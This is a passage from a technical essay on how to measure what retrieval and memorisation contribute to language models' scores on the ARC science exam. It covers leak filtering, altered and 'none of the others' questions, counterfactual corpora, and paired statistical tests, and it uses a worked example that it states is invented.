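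The researchers could not simply delete the options, because some questions would then have many acceptable answers. For example, the exam's answer to "What best describes skin?" is "flexible", but without options many other answers would do. They first removed questions with phrases such as "which of", "most" and "best", which eliminated about half of ARC. Five online workers then answered each remaining question, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers had too little in common. Finally, AI2's reviewers corrected the answers and reworded unclear questions.

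This left 2,985 of the 7,787 questions, which had almost three accepted answers on average. The question about the greatest mass could not be among them, since it contains both "which of" and "most".

The researchers tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, with and without ten sentences retrieved from a large web corpus. For the free-form questions, the search used only the question as its query. They trained one version on ARC-DA and another on ARC-DA plus ARC's multiple-choice questions.

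| Test | No text (%) | Retrieved text (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, trained on ARC-DA, graded by online workers | 72 | 75 | 3 |
| Free-form, trained on both, graded by online workers | 75 | 81 | 6 |
| Free-form, trained on ARC-DA, graded by an expert | 78.8 | 84.0 | 5.2 |
| Free-form, trained on both, graded by an expert | 78.7 | 85.9 | 7.2 |
| Multiple choice, before training on ARC-DA | 86.8 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

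Retrieval therefore helped about as much when neither the search program nor the model was given the answer options. This is good evidence that the gain on ARC doesn't depend entirely on having options in the query. The comparison is inexact because the expert graded 338 development questions, while the multiple-choice scores cover 1,397 test questions. The web corpus may also have contained leaked questions.

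Free-form scores are lower than multiple-choice scores, but Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues conclude that the free-form questions are not necessarily harder. Some become easier because any correct answer counts. For example, one question asks what many animals depend on plants for. The exam's answer is shelter, but ARC-DA also accepts food, which was not one of the exam's options.

ARC-DA also merges the Easy and Challenge Sets because the original labels depended on the answer options. The data still includes the labels, so researchers can report a separate score for the former Challenge questions.

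Grading used to be the main obstacle to free-form tests, but language models can now do most of it. Chandak and colleagues gave a grading model the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the two answers matched. On the mathematics problems, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with the true result. On MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's best questions), recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

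Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, so systems that appear to have nearly solved a multiple-choice exam may still have room to improve. ARC's school questions are much easier, and the drop there may be smaller. However, more than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues examined were unusable without options, and most of the usable ones came from subjects with definite answers, such as mathematics and physics.

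A system can still look up the answers to free-form questions. If it retrieves a web page that describes luster as the mineral property one can see, it has the answer whether it must give a letter or write the word.

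## Tests in which looking up the answer cannot work

Researchers can change the text, the question or the options so that a system that only looks up answers will fail. The table lists seven ways to do this. A system could still pass any of these tests without reasoning.

| Test | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stated answers, keep supporting facts | Leaked questions and stated answers in the corpus | Knowledge from training, option clues |
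| Give every system the same facts | Leaked questions and stated answers, since nobody searches | Knowledge from training, option clues |
| Change the question so that another option is right | Leaked and memorised copies of the original, many option clues | Stated answers to the new question, science learned in training |
| Replace the right option with "none of the others" | Copying the right option | Finding or remembering the answer and noticing that it is missing |
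| Put altered or invented facts in the corpus | Knowledge from training, leaked originals, most option clues | Copying an altered answer that the text states outright |
| Use a new or private exam | Leaked and memorised questions | Stated answers, science learned in training, option clues |
| Ask for the supporting facts | Some lucky guesses and option clues | All the others, if the model can write the explanation afterwards |

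### Deleting the stated answers

For the redwood question, this test means deleting every sentence that says trees change solar energy into chemical energy. The sentence about plants stays, and so does the one that classifies trees as plants. A coverage audit supplies most of the list:

1. Choose questions for which the audit found both a stated answer and supporting facts.
2. Delete the stated answers and any leaked questions, search again, and delete whatever new ones come up.
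3. Check that the search still returns the supporting facts.
4. As a control, restore the corpus, delete the same number of other highly ranked sentences and run the test again.

Suppose a small model gets 50% of these questions right without text, 90% with the full corpus and 75% after the deletion, while the control deletion does not lower its score. The stated answers then account for 15 points. The remaining 25 points above the closed-book score may reflect reasoning from the supporting facts.

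A solver may also succeed by matching words. The sentence about plants contains the wording of the right option, so a solver could pick that option without knowing that a redwood is a plant. A fair test therefore also keeps sentences that match the wrong options, such as one saying that muscles change chemical energy into kinetic energy.

No one seems to have published this test for ARC. *LiveBrowseComp* comes nearest, but it removed all the supporting documents, not just the stated answers. It also found that when an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. *LiveBrowseComp* used hard research questions, and relevant facts may be easier to recognise in school science. Still, a low ARC score after the stated answers are removed could mean that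 the model overlooked the supporting facts, not that it couldn't combine them.

### Giving every system the same facts

Researchers can remove search from the comparison by giving every model the same facts. If those facts are enough to answer the questions, the remaining errors come from how a model uses them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran such a test on GPQA and other science exams, but not on ARC. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, work through each question. They then extracted general statements of fact from its written reasoning, leaving out any mention of the question or its options, and gave these statements to smaller models. The smaller models included Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on nearly a million of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions in mathematics and science. The table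 gives their scores on GPQA.

| Model | Without DeepSeek-R1's facts (%) | With DeepSeek-R1's facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on worked solutions | 39.4 | 54.7 |

The facts added about 15 points to each model's score, and the training added about 11 points with or without the facts. Both models had the same facts in the second column, so the trained model probably made better use of them. Extra science knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap, because a version trained only on mathematics scored 53.8% with the facts.

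The experiment also showed that a model can recall a fact when asked about it but fail to produce it when reasoning through a problem. Li and colleagues extracted facts from the reasoning of a mathematics-trained version of another model, Qwen2.5 7B, as it worked on MMLU Pro. In a quiz on these facts, the original Qwen did about as well as the trained version (82.5% against 81.5%). Yet the original model scored 63.7% on MMLU Pro with these facts in its prompt, compared with 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning.

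Two problems call for caution. First, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasons badly, so its facts may be incomplete, and a remaining error is not necessarily a failure of reasoning. Second, the choice of facts can be a hint. Someone who supplies "trees are plants" and "plants change solar energy into chemical energy" has already done part of the reasoning for the redwood question. The researchers read the facts from 300 solutions and found none that gave away an answer, but a helpful selection is harder to detect than a leaked answer.

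The facts that people wrote for WorldTree would work well in such a test for ARC. Mixing in facts from other questions on the same topic would make the model choose among them.

Li and colleagues also looked for questions that need reasoning even when a model has the knowledge. They kept those that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong when allowed little reasoning and right when allowed a lot, which left 1,260 of 15,567 questions. In a sample, people attributed 90% of the errors made with little reasoning to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. On a four-option exam, such a filter should use several runs, because a model that guesses both times will be wrong and then right on about 19% of questions.

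### Changing the question so that another option is right

Clark and colleagues gave Aristo a question about how city administrators can encourage energy conservation. They then reversed the direction of two options.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lowering parking fees | Lowering parking fees |
| B | Decreasing the cost of gasoline | Increasing the cost of gasoline (right) |
| C | Lowering the cost of bus and subway fares (right) | Raising the cost of bus and subway fares |

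Cheaper fares persuade some people to leave their cars at home, which saves fuel, while cheaper gasoline encourages driving. In the reversed version, more expensive gasoline is the measure that saves fuel. Aristo answered both versions correctly. A system that had memorised the letter C, or the phrase about fares, would have got the reversed version wrong.

But the corpus may also state the answer to the altered question. Many writers have argued that expensive gasoline encourages conservation, and a system would need to retrieve only one such sentence to answer correctly. Researchers who use this design should search the corpus for stated answers to the altered question too.

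One example proves little, so Clark and colleagues also ran five sets of tests on which they had not trained Aristo.

| Skill | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Read short descriptions of four people and pick the one who is not tall | 94% |
| Conjunction | Pick the person who meets two, three, four or five conditions | 98%, 95%, 94%, 80% |
| Polarity | Answer both a question and its reversed version | 67.1% |
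| Factuality | Decide, for example, whether something happened if someone regretted that it happened | 66.5% |
| Counting | Work out how many objects someone is holding | 6% |

To test negation and conjunction, the researchers replaced retrieved sentences with made-up descriptions of Alan, Bob, Charlie and David, so no corpus could contain the answers. When they combined five conditions with a negation, Aristo still scored 75%. The plain negation test may be easier than it looks because only one option is right, so the person who isn't tall is always the odd one out.

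The polarity test gave a point only if Aristo answered both members of a pair correctly. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 25%. A system that ignored the reversed word would give the same answer twice, get exactly one member of each pair right and score zero. If Aristo's chance of being right was the same for every question, and independent within a pair, its score implies an accuracy on single questions of

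$$\sqrt{0.671} \approx 0.82$$

The counting score is below chance because Aristo often chose "three", which was rarely the right answer. After the researchers trained Aristo on tests like these, it answered them almost perfectly, so scores after that training are much weaker evidence of what it learned from science exams. Clark and colleagues conclude that "some form of reasoning" was occurring. That seems fair for negation, conjunction and reversal, though these are simple forms of reasoning.

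### Altered ARC questions in 2025 and 2026

The mildest alteration is to reword a question without changing its answer. A model that has memorised only the original wording should then score lower. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) applied this test to 299 Challenge questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 89% to 83%, and Mistral 7B's from 75% to 69%.

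Faulty paraphrases could account for these drops. Each of the two models reworded the questions for the other, and Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases had added or lost information. If a faulty paraphrase leaves a model guessing among four answers, faults in one paraphrase out of ten would explain Qwen's whole drop.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) had a language model write two new versions of each of 200 Challenge questions, then checked the versions with a program and read some of them. Five open models answered by giving a letter, and their scores on the original and new versions differed by at most one point. Qwen2.5 7B, the model that had lost 6 points in the earlier study, scored 90% on the originals and 91% on the new versions. The two studies used different questions, and the earlier one ran a compressed version of the model, but the comparison suggests that paraphrase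 quality caused much of the earlier drop.

A model may have memorised the exam even when there is no gap. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained StableLM 2 1.6B on 100 Challenge questions with their answers and compared its progress on these with its progress on 100 others.

| Version of the question | Gain from the planted leak (points) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 49 |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 51 |
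| Question and options reworded | 24 |

Rewording only the question did not reduce the gain, because the memorised answer was still among the options. Rewording the options as well still left about half of the gain.

Changing what the question asks works better against memory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of altering exam questions, using ten models that they had trained on the original questions. They measured two things:

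- Resistance is the share of altered questions for which training on the originals does not change whether the model is right.
- Fidelity is the share of questions for which an untrained model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the altered version.

After heavy training on the Challenge Set, resistance was 87% for the unaltered exam and 94% to 98% for the four methods that change a question's meaning. But the fidelity of those methods, meaning the share of questions on which a model's results on the original and altered versions match, was only 73% to 77%. If a model scored 75% on both versions and its results on the two were unrelated, they would still match on 62.5% of the questions. So the altered exam measures something rather different from the original.

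In one of their examples, the original question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The altered one asks how the products compare with those of other neutralisation reactions, which is much harder. A language model also wrote the new answers, and Sun and colleagues found that some were wrong.

Swapping the options keeps the question simpler, but it can also make the answer key wrong. *VarBench* (2024) swaps the options in the ARC question that asks which technology is the most recent, whose original answer is the cellular telephone. Its replacements for the right option include the smartphone and the drone, which are fine, but also the electric car, which is older than the airplane, one of the wrong options. Electric cars date from the nineteenth century.

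### Controls for questions that are harder in themselves

A model may do worse on an altered question because the new version is harder or reads oddly. One control uses questions that no model can have seen. Opoku and Banahene wrote 40 science questions, kept them private and reworded them in the same way as the ARC questions. When answering by letter, two of the five models scored 8.8 points higher on the original wording than on the rewordings. Memory cannot explain that gap, but an auditor who saw it on ARC without a control might well have attributed it to contamination.

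Their combined test, which allows for such ordinary gaps, detected a true 10-point advantage in only 11% of simulations with 200 ARC questions and 40 private ones. The private set should be at least as large as the ARC sample.

The other control is to give both versions to people. Each pupil should see only one version of a question, so that the first doesn't help with the second. The drop that calls for an explanation is then

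$$\text{excess drop} = (m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}) - (h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{altered}})$$

Here *m* is the model's accuracy and *h* is the pupils' accuracy. If the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the pupils' falls from 75% to 70%, the excess is 10 points. This figure is only a guide, because a five-point drop may mean something different for a pupil at 75% than for a model near the top of the scale. No one seems to have published such a comparison for altered ARC questions.

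### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. They used MMLU and a private set of university entrance questions from Spain, in English and Spanish. The table shows some of their results on the English MMLU.

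| Model | Original (%) | Right option replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

Models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, with individual losses of 10% to 93%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that models rely on memory. They argue that the right answer is no longer connected to the question, so a model has to rule out every other option.

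A model that has memorized "luster", or retrieves it from the corpus, can still detect that it is missing from the options and choose "none". A model can also lose points for reasons other than memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below what guessing would give, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The larger loss on the public exam is consistent with contamination, but the two exams also differ in content.

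People find these questions harder as well. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%, a loss of about a third. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, 28 language models lost 30% to 50%. The students and models took different exams, so how much more the models lost than people would is unknown, but the difference is probably much smaller than the models' raw losses suggest.

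Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when that option was right and fell from 64% to 55% when it was wrong. Its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to choose "none of the above".

A better test therefore makes "none" right for some questions and wrong for others, and reports both kinds of error. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, did this with a reading test, QuALITY. When the right option was missing, the 11 models chose a wrong one 10% to 56% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also chose "none" for 18% of the questions that had a right option. The models had to answer without lengthy reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

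Some questions are unsuitable for this format. If a question asks which is heaviest, a puppy, a chicken or a lizard, removing the puppy makes the chicken the heaviest option. Borchmann estimates that 31% of Challenge questions require comparing the options, which suggests that this problem could affect a large part of the set.

Eltahir and colleagues also made elimination harder without removing any answers. They merged the options for five questions about the same passage into one list of 20, and the model had to assign a different answer from the list to each question. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. To check whether the length of the list caused the drop, they replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. All the models then did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the plausible wrong options had caused the losses.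 ARC questions on the same topic could be grouped this way, provided that no question has two right answers in the merged list.

### Putting altered facts in the corpus

A model that has learned school science can answer most ARC questions from memory, however they are worded. False or invented facts in the corpus prevent this because they make the remembered answer wrong.

*aiXamine* (2025) describes FaithEval, a set of 4,992 questions with passages. Some of the questions come from the Challenge Set. Some passages contradict common knowledge, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic. Whether such a passage tests reasoning depends on how much of the answer it gives. If the question asks what a magnet will attract and the passage states that a magnet attracts a wooden spoon, a model only has to copy. The model has to apply the fact if the passage states only that wood is magnetic and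 the right option is a log.

Researchers build the passages in several ways. *Context-DPO* (2024) replaces one thing in a true passage with another of the same kind. Some of its questions require several steps, with one or more of the facts altered. *LastingBench* (2025) finds the passage an answer depends on and rewrites it to contradict the model's existing knowledge.

In this test, the answer scored as right is the false one given in the text, so a model that says wood isn't magnetic fails. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, counted adopting a planted false answer as an error in their experiments. The score here therefore measures whether answers follow the text, not whether they are true, and it will depend heavily on whether the instructions tell the model to trust the text.

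Invented substances avoid the conflict because no training text says what they are. Suppose one version of the corpus says that dravium is a metal and another says that it is a kind of cloth. The question asks which spoon will let the most heat through, and the options are dravium, glass, wood and plastic. The answer is dravium in the first version, because metal conducts heat much better than the other materials, and glass in the second. A model that ignores the corpus will choose the same spoon both times. Giving credit only when both answers in a pair are right removes most of the benefit of guessing.

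A model might still react to single words. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested this with sentences that imagine, for example, that cats are vegetarian, which makes "cabbages" a sensible thing to feed them. The control kept the imagined situation, but the next sentence returned to the real world, where cats eat fish. Most models of the time changed their preference only slightly between the two versions, so they were probably reacting to the word "vegetarian". GPT-3 was somewhat more sensitive to the difference. A similar control for dravium would add a sentence that mentions metal without saying that dravium is a metal.

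### New and private exams

Clark and colleagues also ran Aristo on the New York Regents exams from 2017 to 2019, which were written after the project began and were not in their datasets. It averaged 92.8% on the three fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the eighth-grade ones, compared with 91.6% on the older eighth-grade test questions. This is good evidence that the developers had not fitted Aristo to particular exam papers.

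A high score on a new exam is not evidence against corpus coverage, because new exams still ask about long-established facts. An examiner in 2019 could ask about melting iron, the phases of the Moon or the purpose of a barometer, all of which books had explained for decades. A new exam therefore tests whether a score will carry over to similar exams, not whether the system had to reason.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks whether an exam is new to a model by hiding an answer option and asking the model to restore it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to deduce, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established public exams. The source texts for the new questions may still have been in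 the models' training data, so the models could have known the facts.

To exclude the facts as well, a test has to use recent ones. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on events from the 90 days before it was built, such as sports results and earthquakes. All the models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older set of similar questions, although people needed comparable effort for both. School science includes few facts that recent, but an examiner can instead invent a new experiment, as in the question about garlic and fungus, and ask the pupil to interpret it.

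Private exams stay useful for longer than public ones, but only if few people see them. Testing a commercial model over the internet reveals the questions to the company that runs it.

### Asking for the supporting facts

The last approach is to have the system list the facts that led to its answer. Graders can compare this list with the one in WorldTree, or with EntailmentBank, a related AI2 collection that arranges facts in trees where each conclusion follows from the facts below it. On the forest fire question, for example, the answer "thick bark" would get no credit for reasoning if the explanation was that bark stores water.

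Graders have to accept other valid explanations, since the key gives only one. They also have to leave out questions that only test recall of a name. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the Latin term for a logical fallacy, which even a person can't work out without having met the term. The ARC question about what people call a worldwide increase in temperature also tests recall of a name.

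A model may also give a correct explanation that it did not use to reach its answer. If it has memorised a leaked question, it might choose the option from memory and then write a correct account of photosynthesis. Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, test for this by changing the model's weights. They make the model unlearn one step of its stated reasoning, then have it answer the question again without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model probably used that step to reach its original answer.

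If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have missed the reasoning the model used, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the explanation may not have been the real basis for it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that the method also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. That excludes questions on which writing out the steps changed the answer, where reasoning may have mattered most.

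Researchers can check a retrieval system more simply, because some of the facts it cites are in the retrieved text and not in its weights. They can change one of these facts and ask the question again. Suppose the system picks the dravium spoon and cites the sentence "Dravium is a metal." If it still picks that spoon after researchers change "metal" to "cloth", the cited sentence was not the reason for its answer.

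## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

The system in this section is invented, and so are all its scores. It is a mid-sized language model that searches a frozen copy of the web and reads the ten best passages before it answers. Its developer wants to know how much of its score on the 1,172 Challenge test questions comes from leaked questions, how much from stated answers and how much from text that only supports the right answer. This takes four runs:

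1. Run the model without retrieved text.
2. Run it with the full corpus, and save a list of the few hundred best passages for each question.
3. Delete from these lists every passage that shares 13 words in a row with the question, and any paraphrased copies that a search by meaning finds. Run the model on the ten best passages that remain.
4. Delete the passages that state the answer as well, and run the model again. A language model marks these passages and people check a sample, as in a coverage audit.

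The instruction, the solved examples and the scoring format are the same every time.

| Text the model can retrieve (invented example) | Right answers | Accuracy | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 78.0% | ±2.4 |
| Corpus without leaked questions or stated answers | 949 | 81.0% | ±2.2 |
| Corpus without leaked questions | 984 | 84.0% | ±2.1 |
| Full corpus | 1,031 | 88.0% | ±1.9 |

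Retrieval adds 117 right answers, which split as follows:

$$\underbrace{117}_{\text{retrieval gain}} = \underbrace{47}_{\text{leaked questions}} + \underbrace{35}_{\text{stated answers}} + \underbrace{35}_{\text{other text}}$$

Leaked questions account for about 40% of the gain, and the other two parts for about 30% each.

The 47 right answers added by leaks are probably more than a real system would gain. The inflation formula and Li and colleagues' count of leaked questions imply that leaks could add at most about 62 right answers to a closed-book score of 78%. The invented system gains three quarters of that maximum, whereas the evidence from MMLU suggested about a third.

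### What the last 35 answers show

The last 35 are the most interesting for testing reasoning, because retrieved text raised the score even though the annotators found no passage that stated the answer.

This doesn't show that the model reasoned, because a passage may have contained the wording of the right option or prompted the model to use something it had learned in training. The follow-up test is to change a supporting fact, as in the dravium example, and check whether the model's choice changes with it.

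These runs also can't rule out that some of the 914 correct closed-book answers came from memorised questions. Testing for that requires private questions of the same difficulty, or altered versions of the ARC questions. If the model scored 70% closed-book on a large private set, memorisation could plausibly explain the 8-point difference, which is about 94 ARC answers, nearly as many as retrieval added.

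### What the margins of error cover

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an exam as a random sample from all the similar questions that examiners could have set. The 95% margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. With 1,172 questions, this gives 2.5 points at 25%, the score for guessing, and 1.9 points at 88%.

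The margin covers only the luck of which questions are on the exam and, when the model answers each question once, the luck of that one answer. It does not cover leaks, faulty answer keys or a badly chosen prompt. Margins in published work may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%.

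### Why runs on the same questions need a paired test

If we treat the two runs as separate exams, the last 35 answers could be due to chance. The interval for the closed-book score runs up to 80.4%, so it overlaps the interval for the corpus without leaks or stated answers, which starts at 78.7%. The difference between the two scores is 3.0 points, which is within its margin of error of 3.3 points.

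But both runs used the same questions. If the exam happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise, and the difference hardly changes. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the runs one question at a time.

The usual choice for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes it as a comparison of fixes and breaks. The test ignores every question on which the two runs agree. Suppose that the retrieved text turns 60 wrong answers into right ones and 25 right answers into wrong ones. If the text made no real difference, each of these 85 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like 85 tosses of a coin. The difference between heads and tails in 85 tosses has a standard deviation of √85, or 9.2, so

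$$z = \frac{60 - 25}{\sqrt{60 + 25}} = \frac{35}{9.2} \approx 3.8$$

A split this uneven would happen by chance about 0.02% of the time, so the text almost certainly helped. The same net gain of 35 would be much weaker evidence if it came from 235 fixes and 200 breaks, because *z* would be only 1.7.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before dividing, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. This "continuity correction" lowers *z* to 3.7 here. When few answers change, an exact coin-toss calculation is better. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free statistics program for evaluations, switches to it when fewer than 25 answers differ.

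The next table gives invented counts for all three parts of the gain.

| Text added to the corpus | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | Margin of error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that does not state the answer | 60 | 25 | 35 | ±18 | 3.8 |
| Stated answers | 44 | 9 | 35 | ±14 | 4.8 |
| Leaked questions | 52 | 5 | 47 | ±15 | 6.2 |

All three parts are clearly above zero, but their sizes are rough estimates. The first could be anywhere from 17 to 53 of the 117 questions (15% to 45%). The developer can't say which part is largest.

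A paired test requires each model's answer to every question. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models but had only their totals, so used a weaker unpaired test. After a correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking could have been due to chance, even though the exam had 14,042 questions. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

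### How little 100 questions can settle

Suppose the developer saves money by testing the system on 100 random questions. At 88%, the margin of error grows to 6.4 points. The text that does not state the answer would produce about five fixes and two breaks, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 45% of the time. Even five fixes and no breaks would happen by chance 6% of the time. A sample of 100 therefore can't show where the gain comes from, though it might show that retrieval helps at all. The full gain of 10 points could appear as 13 fixes and three breaks, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 2% of the time.

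Published results have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues left one collection of text out of their corpus at a time. When they left out one set of academic papers, the score on GPQA's 78 biology questions rose from 44.9% (35 right) to 50.0% (39 right). Even in the strongest case for a real effect, where four wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight, so the rise is no evidence that the papers did harm.

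In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on questions with incomplete background text, but an exact test gave a p-value of 0.39. Those figures would fit a 28-question exam in which one model alone was right on eight questions and the other alone was right on four. Even with 268 questions, *DRBENCHER* (2026) could not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 20.1%, from Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 17.9%.

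Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% level, it reduces to

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two runs on a single question. With 60 fixes and 25 breaks in 1,172 questions, *v* is about 0.072, and detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 630 questions. Miller's own illustration assumes a larger variance and arrives at 969. The full Challenge test is therefore large enough to detect a part of this size, but half of it might not be.

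### Choices that change the split

The effect attributed to each kind of text depends on which is deleted first. The developer started with the leaked questions. Suppose a fifth run deletes only the stated answers, and the score falls from 1,031 to 1,019. Deleting the leaked questions as well lowers it to 949, as before. Stated answers now seem to account for 12 questions instead of 35, and leaked questions for 70 instead of 47.

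Both splits are correct. For 23 questions, the corpus holds both a leaked copy and a stated answer, and the model can answer from either one. Each split attributes all 23 to whichever kind of text the developer deleted last. The clearest summary is 47 answers that depend on a leaked question, 12 that depend on a stated answer and 23 for which either is enough.

A developer who can run only one order should usually delete the leaked questions first. A new exam has no leaked copies yet, so 984 is the best of the four scores for predicting the result on a new exam, provided that memorised questions did not raise the closed-book score.

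**Overlap threshold.** Published filters differ widely, and Lyu and colleagues used two rules in one paper. The next table shows how the choice of rule might change the invented split, assuming the later check for stated answers catches every copy the rule misses.

| Passages deleted as leaked | Leaked questions | Stated answers | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% similar to the question | 19 | 63 | 35 |
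| Share 13 words in a row with it | 47 | 35 | 35 |
| Share 8 words in a row with it | 61 | 21 | 35 |

A lenient rule puts copied exam questions in the column for stated answers, while a strict one puts textbook sentences in the column for leaks. The last column stays at 35 only because of the assumption. If the lenient rule misses copies that account for 28 answers and the later check misses half of those, the last column rises to 49 because leaked exam questions are counted as evidence of reasoning. A strict rule can lower the last column by deleting supporting facts that happen to share a phrase with the question.

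**Replacement of deleted passages.** If the filter deletes three of the ten passages for a question, the developer can give the model the remaining seven or, as Shao and colleagues did, replace the deleted ones with the next best, which keeps the prompt about the same length. The replacements may contain leaks too, so the filter has to check the whole saved list. Without replacement, the score might be 971 instead of 984. Leaks would then seem to account for 60 correct answers, although 13 of those were lost because the model had less to read.

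A language model can give different answers to the same question in different runs. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in the next, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18.

The developer can measure this variation by running the system twice with nothing changed. Suppose 40 of the 1,172 answers differ, about 20 in each direction. The net difference between two such runs then has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 questions, and can easily reach 12. Many of the 60 fixes and most of the 25 breaks may be this kind of variation rather than effects of the text. McNemar's test already allows for this, but the variation makes a real effect harder to detect.

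Averaging five runs of each version reduces the 12 to between 5 and 6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only differences of about 11 points or more, while a paired comparison of averaged runs can detect differences as small as 2 to 4 points.

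Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, even if that seems simpler, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make its scores vary more from question to question. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

The search can also vary. Lyu and colleagues note that web search engines do not always return the same results. On two parts of their corpus, their fast approximate search found only about 80% of the ten best passages identified by an exact search. Rebuilding the index may change which passages it returns. Saving the passages from the first search lets every later run start from the same lists.

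### What current standards ask for

No current standard seems to cover all the figures a reader would need to judge a retrieval system's exam score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, run several trials per question, keep full logs, and record the model version, prompts and scoring settings.

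The document warns that models may search for an exam's answers online, and it recommends turning off internet access when the test doesn't need it. This doesn't help with a system whose purpose is to search the web. The document has no item for the retrieval corpus, the leak rate or a score after leak filtering, partly because its scope excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

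The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on the same subject in January 2026. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and one of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, presents statistical models that often measure a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

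### What a report should state

The table lists what a report on a retrieval system's ARC score should include, and how to read a published score if an item is missing.

| What to state | How to read a score without it |
|---|---|
| The corpus, its version and its date | Assume that the corpus may contain the exam, which has been public since 2018. |
| Whether the search query included the answer options | Assume that it did, and that the search itself may have helped to pick the answer. |
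| The scoring format: options together or separately | Do not compare the score with one from another paper. The format alone can change it by more than 20 points. |
| The closed-book score, from the same model and format | Do not credit any part of the score to retrieval. |
| The leak rate, the rule for finding leaks, and how often the answer was with the question | Treat the leak rate as unknown, not as zero. For a system that searches the web, a quarter of the questions is a reasonable guess. |
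| The score after leak filtering, and whether other passages replaced the deleted ones | Expect a lower score on a new exam. The inflation formula gives the most that leaks could have added. |
| The retrieved passages for each question | Treat statements about coverage or leaks as claims that outsiders cannot check. |
| The answer to each question in every run | Treat differences of less than about 3 points as undecided. |

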